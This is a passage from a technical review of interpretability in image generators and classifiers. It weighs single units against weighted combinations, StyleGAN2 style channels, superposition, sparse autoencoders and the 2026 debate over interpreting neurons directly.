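A single unit's output is a weighted sum of the layer's units in which all the other units have zero weight. A layer with a perfect window unit would therefore pass Xu and Zheng's test, and so would the invented layer in which all four units mix windows with lamps. Their results show that objects are easy to read from the units together, which can be true with or without dedicated units.

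When units are correlated, the fitted weights cannot show whether one unit or many carry an object. If two window units always have the same activation, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all give the same prediction. The first set suggests that one unit alone represents the window, while the last suggests that the second unit's activation is evidence against a window. A more informative experiment would limit the read-out to one unit, then two, four and eight, and measure how much the score rises at each step.

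The window IoU of 76.2% is far higher than the usual scores of single units from dissection, but the two methods differ in almost everything that affects the score, so the numbers can't be compared directly.

| | Dissection of the kitchen generator | Linear read-out |
|---|---|---|
| Units | One | All units in all internal layers |
| Finest grid | 16×16 in layer5 | 256×256 for bedrooms |
| A pixel counts as window if | The unit's activation is in its top 1% | Windows have the highest score of any class |
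| Use of labels | To name the unit | To fit thousands of weights |
| IoU | Pooled over all pictures | Computed for each picture, then averaged |
| Reference segmenter | Unified Perceptual Parsing | DeepLabV3 |

How IoU is averaged can by itself change the result greatly. In the earlier example of 100 kitchens, the unit that covers only the ten large windows has a pooled IoU of 77% but an average per-picture IoU of 10%.

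### One unit against many on the same pictures

A fair comparison of one unit with many needs the same pictures, labels and score for both. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) reports such a comparison for image classifiers, but nobody appears to have published one for a GAN. The paper used AlexNet and photographs labeled with objects, parts, materials, colors and other concepts. For each concept, it compared the best single unit in a layer with a weighted sum of all the layer's units. The table shows how often the weighted sum did at least as well as the single unit on photographs not used for fitting.

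| AlexNet layer | Outlining the concept | Deciding whether it is present |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% of concepts | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

When the weighted sum did worse than a single unit, the concept usually had few training examples, which led to overfitting, or covered less than 1% of the picture. These cases are therefore weak evidence that one unit carried all the information about those concepts.

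A few units gave most of the gain in outlining objects, and performance in conv5 peaked at about 16 units. For parts and materials it peaked at eight units, and for colors at 128. Performance at deciding whether a concept is present leveled off by about 50 units for most categories.

The outlining test was somewhat unfair to single units. Fong and Vedaldi counted a unit as active only on its top 0.5% of positions, and used the same on-or-off values in the weighted sum. Under this rule, one unit can rarely cover a large object, while 16 units can each cover part of it. The presence test avoids this problem because it uses each unit's average activation without a threshold. However, the single unit tested was the one with the largest weight in the full sum, and another might have done better alone. The threshold and the choice of unit probably both exaggerate the advantage of combining units,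 but neither is likely to account for all of it.

Fong and Vedaldi also found misses much like those of unit 314. For dogs and trains, the best unit had an IoU of exactly 0 on many photographs that contained them, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. Many units also matched more than one concept. Unit 66 in conv5 matched the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and some units were the best match for more than 20 concepts. Units and concepts in AlexNet therefore do not generally correspond one to one, and most concepts benefit from using several units.

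For about 82% of the concepts in conv5, units with a higher IoU tended to get larger positive weights in a weighted sum of units. So dissection is a reasonable way to find the main contributors even when no single unit is enough.

It is unclear how far these results apply to generators. Combining units improved performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in versions of AlexNet trained without labels, for example to predict sounds or follow moving objects. GANs also learn without object labels, which is a weak reason to expect generators to spread objects over more units than classifiers do.

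Other classifiers show a similar advantage for combinations of units. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, on 5,000 pictures from 100 classes. The score is the probability that a picture of the class ranks above a picture of another class, so guessing gives 0.5. In the early blocks of the network, the best single unit averaged 0.782 and eight units together averaged 0.884. (Unit 314's 78.2% is a different measure, and the matching digits are a coincidence.) The study chose the units on one half of the pictures and tested them on the other, so the gain does not come from fitting the test pictures. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) found that clusters of activations detected parts of objects much better than single units did, and that classifiers trained with labels on the same layer did better still.

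*Complete or Sparse* (2026) examines theoretically when a network should have dedicated units, assuming that only a few of many possible concepts are present at once and that activations cannot be negative. Under these assumptions, the best code gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and otherwise spreads the concepts over several neurons, as the superposition hypothesis also predicts.

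A kitchen generator satisfies these assumptions only partly. Most of the hundreds of object classes are absent from any one kitchen, so few concepts are present at a time. But Progressive GAN's units can have negative activations, and nobody knows how many concepts the 512 units of layer5 represent. They must encode colors, positions, lighting and perspective as well as objects, so the number could easily exceed 512.

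### Style channels in StyleGAN2

The best evidence for dedicated channels in a generator comes from StyleGAN2, which controls its feature maps differently from Progressive GAN. A small network first turns the random vector $\mathbf{z}$ into another vector of 512 numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. From $\mathbf{w}$, each layer computes a separate number for each of its channels, and this number scales the channel's entire feature map:

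$$A'_c(p) = \sigma_c\,A_c(p).$$

The style channel $\sigma_c$ is a single number for the whole picture, whereas a unit's activation varies from position to position. Doubling $\sigma_c$ doubles the feature map everywhere, so it strengthens whatever the map contains without changing where it appears in the picture.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, measured the disentanglement and completeness of these channels in a face generator. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each with 40 classifiers for attributes such as gray hair, smiling and lipstick. They used the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. For each attribute, they kept the 2% of faces that scored highest and the 2% that scored lowest, and trained models to predict the attribute from the numbers inside the generator. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of these predictions.

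| Numbers used for the prediction | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector $\mathbf{z}$ | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Vector $\mathbf{w}$, the usual latent space | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ and the style channels allow almost equally good predictions, so they differ mainly in how they arrange the information. The style channels' completeness of 0.87 is what an attribute would get if its importance were divided equally among about three of the generator's 9,088 channels. The 0.57 for $\mathbf{w}$ corresponds to an equal split among about 15 of its 512 numbers. The style channels' disentanglement of 0.75 corresponds to a channel that divides its importance equally between two or three of the 31 attributes, and the 0.54 for $\mathbf{w}$ corresponds to an equal split among about five. Style channels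 therefore come much closer to one channel per attribute than $\mathbf{w}$ does, but they do not reach it on average.

Disentanglement is a poor guide to individual channels because it depends on how the importance outside a channel's main attribute is distributed. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that a unit can score low even if it captures one factor well and all others equally poorly. With 31 attributes, a channel with 60% of its importance on gray hair and the rest spread evenly over the others scores 0.41. A channel divided equally between gray hair and smiling scores 0.80, although it is the worse candidate for a gray-hair channel.

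The scores also depend on the sample. In a second comparison, Wu and colleagues made less natural faces by giving each layer a different $\mathbf{w}$. With these faces and 25 attributes, the style channels scored 0.63 for disentanglement and 0.81 for completeness, still better than the alternative's 0.54 and 0.64.

Keeping only the 2% of faces at each end also makes prediction easier, because it removes the 96% that the classifiers were less certain about. The test of unit 314 had no such gap between its two groups of kitchens, so the accuracies of the two tests are not comparable. High scores for hair and smiles also do not show that bedroom windows have dedicated channels.

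#### Channels for bedrooms and cars

For bedrooms and cars, Wu and colleagues located each channel's effect by computing how strongly each part of a picture would change with a small change in the channel, then marking the most sensitive area. They compared this area with objects that a segmentation model had found. They counted a channel as local if the same kind of region was the best match for the area in most of 1,000 pictures and no other kind was the best match more than half as often.

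| Generator | Local channels | Channels that scale feature maps | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | 6,048 | Clothes 34.9%, hair 21% |
| Bedrooms | 421 | 5,376 | Beds 27.6% |
| Cars | 913 | 5,952 | Windows 33.1%, wheels 27.3% |

Most local channels are in the middle layers, where Bau and colleagues found the most object units in Progressive GAN. Only 8% of channels are local for bedrooms, compared with 31% for faces. One possible reason is that faces in the training photographs are aligned, so eyes and hair are always in similar places, while bedroom furniture can be anywhere.

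In the car generator, about 300 channels, a third of the local ones, are for windows. These need not all control whether windows are present, since Wu and colleagues found that channels for the same region usually changed different features. For the ear, for example, separate channels controlled whether it was visible, what shape it had and whether it had an earring. Only the channel for visibility resembles a detector of presence. Nearly all pictures of cars have windows, so most of the 300 channels probably affect how the windows look rather than whether there are any.

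Wu and colleagues also searched for channels that control face attributes, by comparing the styles of 1,000 clear examples with the average style and checking the top 30 channels by eye. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes. Black hair and gray hair had exactly one each, while bangs had several, each for a different hairstyle. They found no single channel for the other ten, which include broad attributes such as "young" and "chubby".

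A single channel that changes an attribute may not produce it fully. In *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used one channel to add a goatee to a face, but the beard was incomplete because the channel's feature map was active on only part of the chin. Scaling a feature map cannot fill in positions where it is close to zero. The researchers produced a full goatee by changing several style channels together with the feature maps that those channels scale.

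The number of channels needed also differs between attributes. Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, could control lipstick with one channel, but eyeglasses involved several. Eyeglasses are more like a window in a kitchen than lipstick is, because the generator has to add an object instead of recoloring something already there.

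## Whether single units are the right parts of a network to interpret

One channel of StyleGAN2 can control gray hair, while controlling eyeglasses takes several. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to interpret each unit separately or look for other directions in a layer's activation space, where each unit is an axis and every weighted sum of units is a direction. Much of the field moved from units to other directions around 2023, and in 2026 several groups argued for returning to units. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from language models.

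### The case for units

The architecture fixes the units before training begins, so everyone who studies layer5 of the kitchen generator studies the same 512 units and can find them or switch them off without training anything. The layer's activation space has infinitely many other directions, so finding a useful one takes data, a fitting method and often labels.

There is also a mathematical reason to single out the units. Suppose a layer produces the activations $\mathbf{r}$ at one grid cell and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix $W$. For any rotation $R$,

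$$W\mathbf{r} = (WR^{-1})(R\mathbf{r}),$$

so rotating the activations and adjusting the weights to match gives exactly the same result. If a network contained only steps like this, its units would be no more meaningful than any other set of perpendicular axes. The nonlinear step breaks the symmetry because it treats each unit's number separately.

In Progressive GAN, only the nonlinear step treats single units differently from other directions in activation space. Pixelwise normalization depends on the length of the activation vector, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and doubling the grid copies whole vectors. The nonlinear step is fairly mild because it keeps a fifth of every negative value, so there is somewhat less reason to treat this generator's units as special than units in a network that sets negative values to zero.

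Changing the nonlinear step can make units easier to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a language model in which this change raised the share of neurons (units) for which people could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%. The model performed as well as before. But the change may have made some of the remaining concepts harder to find, so a higher share of interpretable units does not guarantee that the whole network is easier to understand.

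### Units with several meanings

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units. At most 512 directions in layer5 can be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions there typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044, so a strong signal along one adds only a little to the signal along the other. This overlap causes little interference if few concepts are present at once.

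*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same. If one object raises the activations of two units, and another object raises one unit's activation and lowers the other's, both units are polysemantic. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees then gives each object its own axis. With superposition, no rotation can give every concept its own axis, because there are more concepts than axes.

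The idea that a concept can be spread over several units is much older than this debate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. The survey lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. "Hypothesis" is a fair description because superposition explains many observations, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most polysemantic units.

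### Three objects on two units

An invented example shows how superposition would affect the tests used on generators. Units A and B together represent three objects at one grid cell: windows, lamps and stools. A window adds 2 to both units. A lamp adds 2 to A and subtracts 4 from B, while a stool subtracts 4 from A and adds 2 to B.

| Objects at the cell | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
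| Window | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lamp | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Stool | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Window and lamp | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Window and stool | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Lamp and stool | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later layers draw a window where A + B is above 1, a lamp where B is below −1 and a stool where A is below −1. These rules work in the first seven cases but fail in the last, because a cell with all three objects has the same values of A and B as an empty one.

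No threshold on A or B alone separates the cells with windows from the others. A is equally high for a window and a lamp, and negative for a window with a stool in front of it. B has the same problem, with lamps and stools swapped.

The peak activation hides some of this. A large window covers many cells, and at least one probably has no stools in it, so A would pass a threshold of 1 in nearly every kitchen with a large window. It would also pass in every kitchen with a lamp in a cell without stools. If 43.6% of the kitchens without large windows had such a lamp, A would predict large windows with a balanced accuracy of 78.2%, the same as unit 314. Unit 314 can't work exactly like this, because it also misses some large windows, but a shared unit could easily score as high.

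Dissection would label A either "window" or "lamp", depending on which had the higher IoU, and would not report the other. Because it uses only high activations, it would also miss that a low value of A identifies stools correctly in all seven cases and that a low value of B identifies lamps. Windows are the only objects that no single unit identifies by either a high or a low value.

Ablation is also misleading. Setting A to zero at a cell with a lone window lowers A + B from 4 to 2, so the window stays and A seems unnecessary. At a cell with a lone stool, the same ablation changes (A, B) from (−4, 2) to (0, 2), which removes the stool and draws a window in its place. An experimenter who looked only at windows might conclude that A suppresses them.

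A new unit that computed A + B would be a good window detector. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. It uses the convex hull of a set of activation vectors, which is the solid shape formed by filling in the space between them. For a finite set of examples, one unit with suitable weights can separate the vectors with the object from those without it if and only if the hulls of the two groups do not touch. Several units that must all be active together require only that no vector without the object lies inside the hull of those with it. In the example, adding the cell with all three objects breaks both conditions, because its values are the same as those of an empty cell.

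The example also suggests why superposition may do relatively little harm in a convolutional generator. A window on the left of the picture and a lamp on the right use different cells, so their signals are not added together, although the later convolutions mix neighboring cells. Interference matters mainly where objects overlap or touch. In a kitchen, a generator can therefore reuse the same units quite freely for objects that usually stand apart.

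### Sparse autoencoders

If objects lie along directions that nobody has labeled, researchers need a way to find them. The main method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. For an activation vector $\mathbf{r}$, a common version computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \max\left(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},$$

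and training minimizes $\lVert\mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1$. The first term rewards an accurate copy $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and the second keeps most entries of $\mathbf{a}$ at zero. Each entry is called a feature, and there are usually more features than units. In the example above, an SAE with three features could learn the directions (2, 2), (2, −4) and (−4, 2), one for each object. It would need no labels to do so.

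By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Their survey also describes how SAEs fail. Some features are never active, others duplicate one another, and training an SAE from a different random starting point can produce different features for the same network. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive on inputs where a more specific one is active instead. A "window" feature might stay inactive on arched windows because another feature represents them, and it would then have misses much like those of unit 314.

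A sparse autoencoder fitted to a network with random weights can score well on common summary metrics, so a good score doesn't show that the features reflect something the network learned. Claims about single units need a similar control, such as a comparison with random directions in the same layer.

### The return to units

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover the cat-and-car neuron. The essay now describes that neuron as a detector of V shapes, which occur in a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics reported in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that the neuron also responds to the corners of pool tables and the noses of bullet trains, and that round shapes inhibit it.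 A later revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata's broader explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones during training. In a language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

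The evidence from image models is the most relevant to GANs. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable, but 99 to 100% were after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, we would instead expect neurons in smaller networks to respond to more mixtures of unrelated things.

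In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. Cammarata counts the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation as separate poles. Neurons in this type of model can be strongly active in either direction because they multiply two numbers, one of which acts as a gate.

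Counting each pole separately makes units look simpler than counting whole neurons would. In the three-object example, A has one job at its negative pole (stools) and two at its positive pole (windows and lamps), for a total of three. If 10% of poles lack a single main job and every neuron has two poles, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of those have two different jobs in total. Separating the poles is still reasonable because the two signs push the next layer in opposite directions. Most studies of GAN units have looked only at the positive pole.

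Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons do instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the signal that later layers receive. The researchers translated these contributions into words and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

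One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its contribution is the same in both settings. It adds the name only when its activation is negative, so a search for high activations would miss this. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. An interpretable unit can therefore be one of many that share a task.

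Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supported Cammarata's argument with more systematic measurements. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easy for the same reason that ImageNet was an easy test for the airplane unit. Using the descriptions, a model also simulated a neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

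They found that most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If GAN units behaved the same way, dissection's top-1% threshold would cover a third of the influential positive activations and none of the negative ones. Someone could test this in the kitchen generator by keeping only the strongest 8% of activations in layer5, about 40 of the 512 units at each cell, and checking whether the windows still appear.

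In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described with as few neurons as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control its behavior on a grammar task. That is few for a language model, but still many more than one neuron per task.

Single units do less well when judged on prediction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. In image networks, weighted sums of units also predict better than single units.

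### Replies to the claim

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but said its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Several of the work's examples still looked polysemantic to him. This is the most serious objection, because almost any two objects share some visual feature. The description "V shape" became persuasive when it also accounted for flames and bullet trains, which were not in the original puzzle. A description invented after seeing the images deserves much less trust until it has predicted new ones.

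The size of the improvement is also uncertain. OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, judged only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that this figure and the 90% figure are not directly comparable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a closer comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the change. Better tools explain some of it, and a more generous standard may explain the rest.

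In the same article, Nanda also worries about completeness, because knowing a neuron's main function does not reveal everything it does in combination with others. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, including ones outside the training data. A unit's main meaning in ordinary examples is weak evidence about such situations.

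A third view is that the right parts are curved shapes in activation space, rather than units or straight directions. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects evidence that some concepts form such shapes. In image models, for instance, colors lie on smooth surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. A single unit could suit the yes-or-no matter of whether a window is present, but the window's color or the angle of its frame might need a curved surface.

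### From language models to image generators

These results on language models don't settle how a GAN represents windows. Progressive GAN has no gates, and it was trained against a discriminator instead of on text. It is also much smaller, with 4,032 units in its 14 internal layers, while GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. Barez and colleagues list whether interpretability methods transfer beyond transformers, the architecture behind language models, among the field's open problems.

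Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are closer to the GAN case, because InceptionV1 is a convolutional network with units like a GAN's. But it is a classifier, so its last layers, unlike a generator's, can ignore where the edges of a window are. If the finding about size carries over anyway, a small generator should have broad units, such as one for any bright framed opening. Such a unit would have one coherent meaning but still be a mediocre window detector. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept in its own right, so a unit is polysemantic only relative to the words people have.

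Anyone who proposes "bright framed opening" as the meaning of unit 314 would need to test that description on new pictures. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed such a test for classifiers in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They cluster the image patches that most activate a unit, propose a description for each cluster, and have a text-to-image model generate new pictures from each description. They measure the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that strongly activate the unit. For one ResNet-18 unit with two proposed descriptions, the rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards".

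In the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, pictures that fit a unit's dissection label activated the unit less than half the time on average (45%), compared with 86% for Ji and colleagues' labels. Part of this gap probably arises because their procedure removes descriptions that fail the check and units without a clear pattern.

The activation rate measures how often a unit activates on pictures that fit its label, so a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pet unit, can still score 100%. A fair check also needs pictures that do not fit the label.

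A generator does not take images as input, so one could instead generate many kitchens, have people or a vision-language model sort them by whether they contain a bright framed opening, and measure unit 314's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

### What each side expects of a window unit

The two explanations make different predictions about unit 314's errors and about what would happen in other generators.

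| Test | If meanings branch out from one another | If the network packs unrelated things together |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the false alarms | Look like windows, such as glass doors and framed pictures | Include objects with no visual link to windows |
| Retraining from new random weights | Window units have similar extra meanings | Window units have different extra meanings |
| More units in the layer | Separate units for different types of window | Fewer unrelated extra meanings |
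| Best SAE feature compared with the best unit | Little improvement in detecting windows | Large improvement |

The false alarms are the easiest place to start, but judging whether an object "looks like a window" risks the same looseness that Nanda criticized. A blind comparison would help. Raters could see several windows that activate unit 314 and two groups of false alarms, one from unit 314 and one from an unrelated unit, and guess which group belongs with the windows. If the extra meanings were arbitrary, the raters would be right about half the time. The groups should exclude false alarms that contain a small window, because raters could pick the right group from the window alone.

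Retraining the generator from different starting weights is a stronger test because it depends less on judgments of similarity. If a network assigns objects to shared units arbitrarily, it has many equally good ways to do so, and the pairings should change with the starting weights. The window unit might also respond to stools in one generator and to plants in another. If window units in ten generators all responded to glass doors as well, arbitrary assignment would be a poor explanation. The test would have to exclude objects that often appear near windows, since any window unit might learn to respond to them from the training photographs.

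The comparison with an SAE needs the most care, because an SAE with thousands of features gives researchers thousands of chances to find one that predicts windows well, while layer5 has only 512 units. Researchers would have to choose the best unit and the best feature on one set of kitchen images and test both on another. They should also test a small group of window units together, because a feature that just adds up several narrow window units would beat each of them even if every unit had only one meaning.
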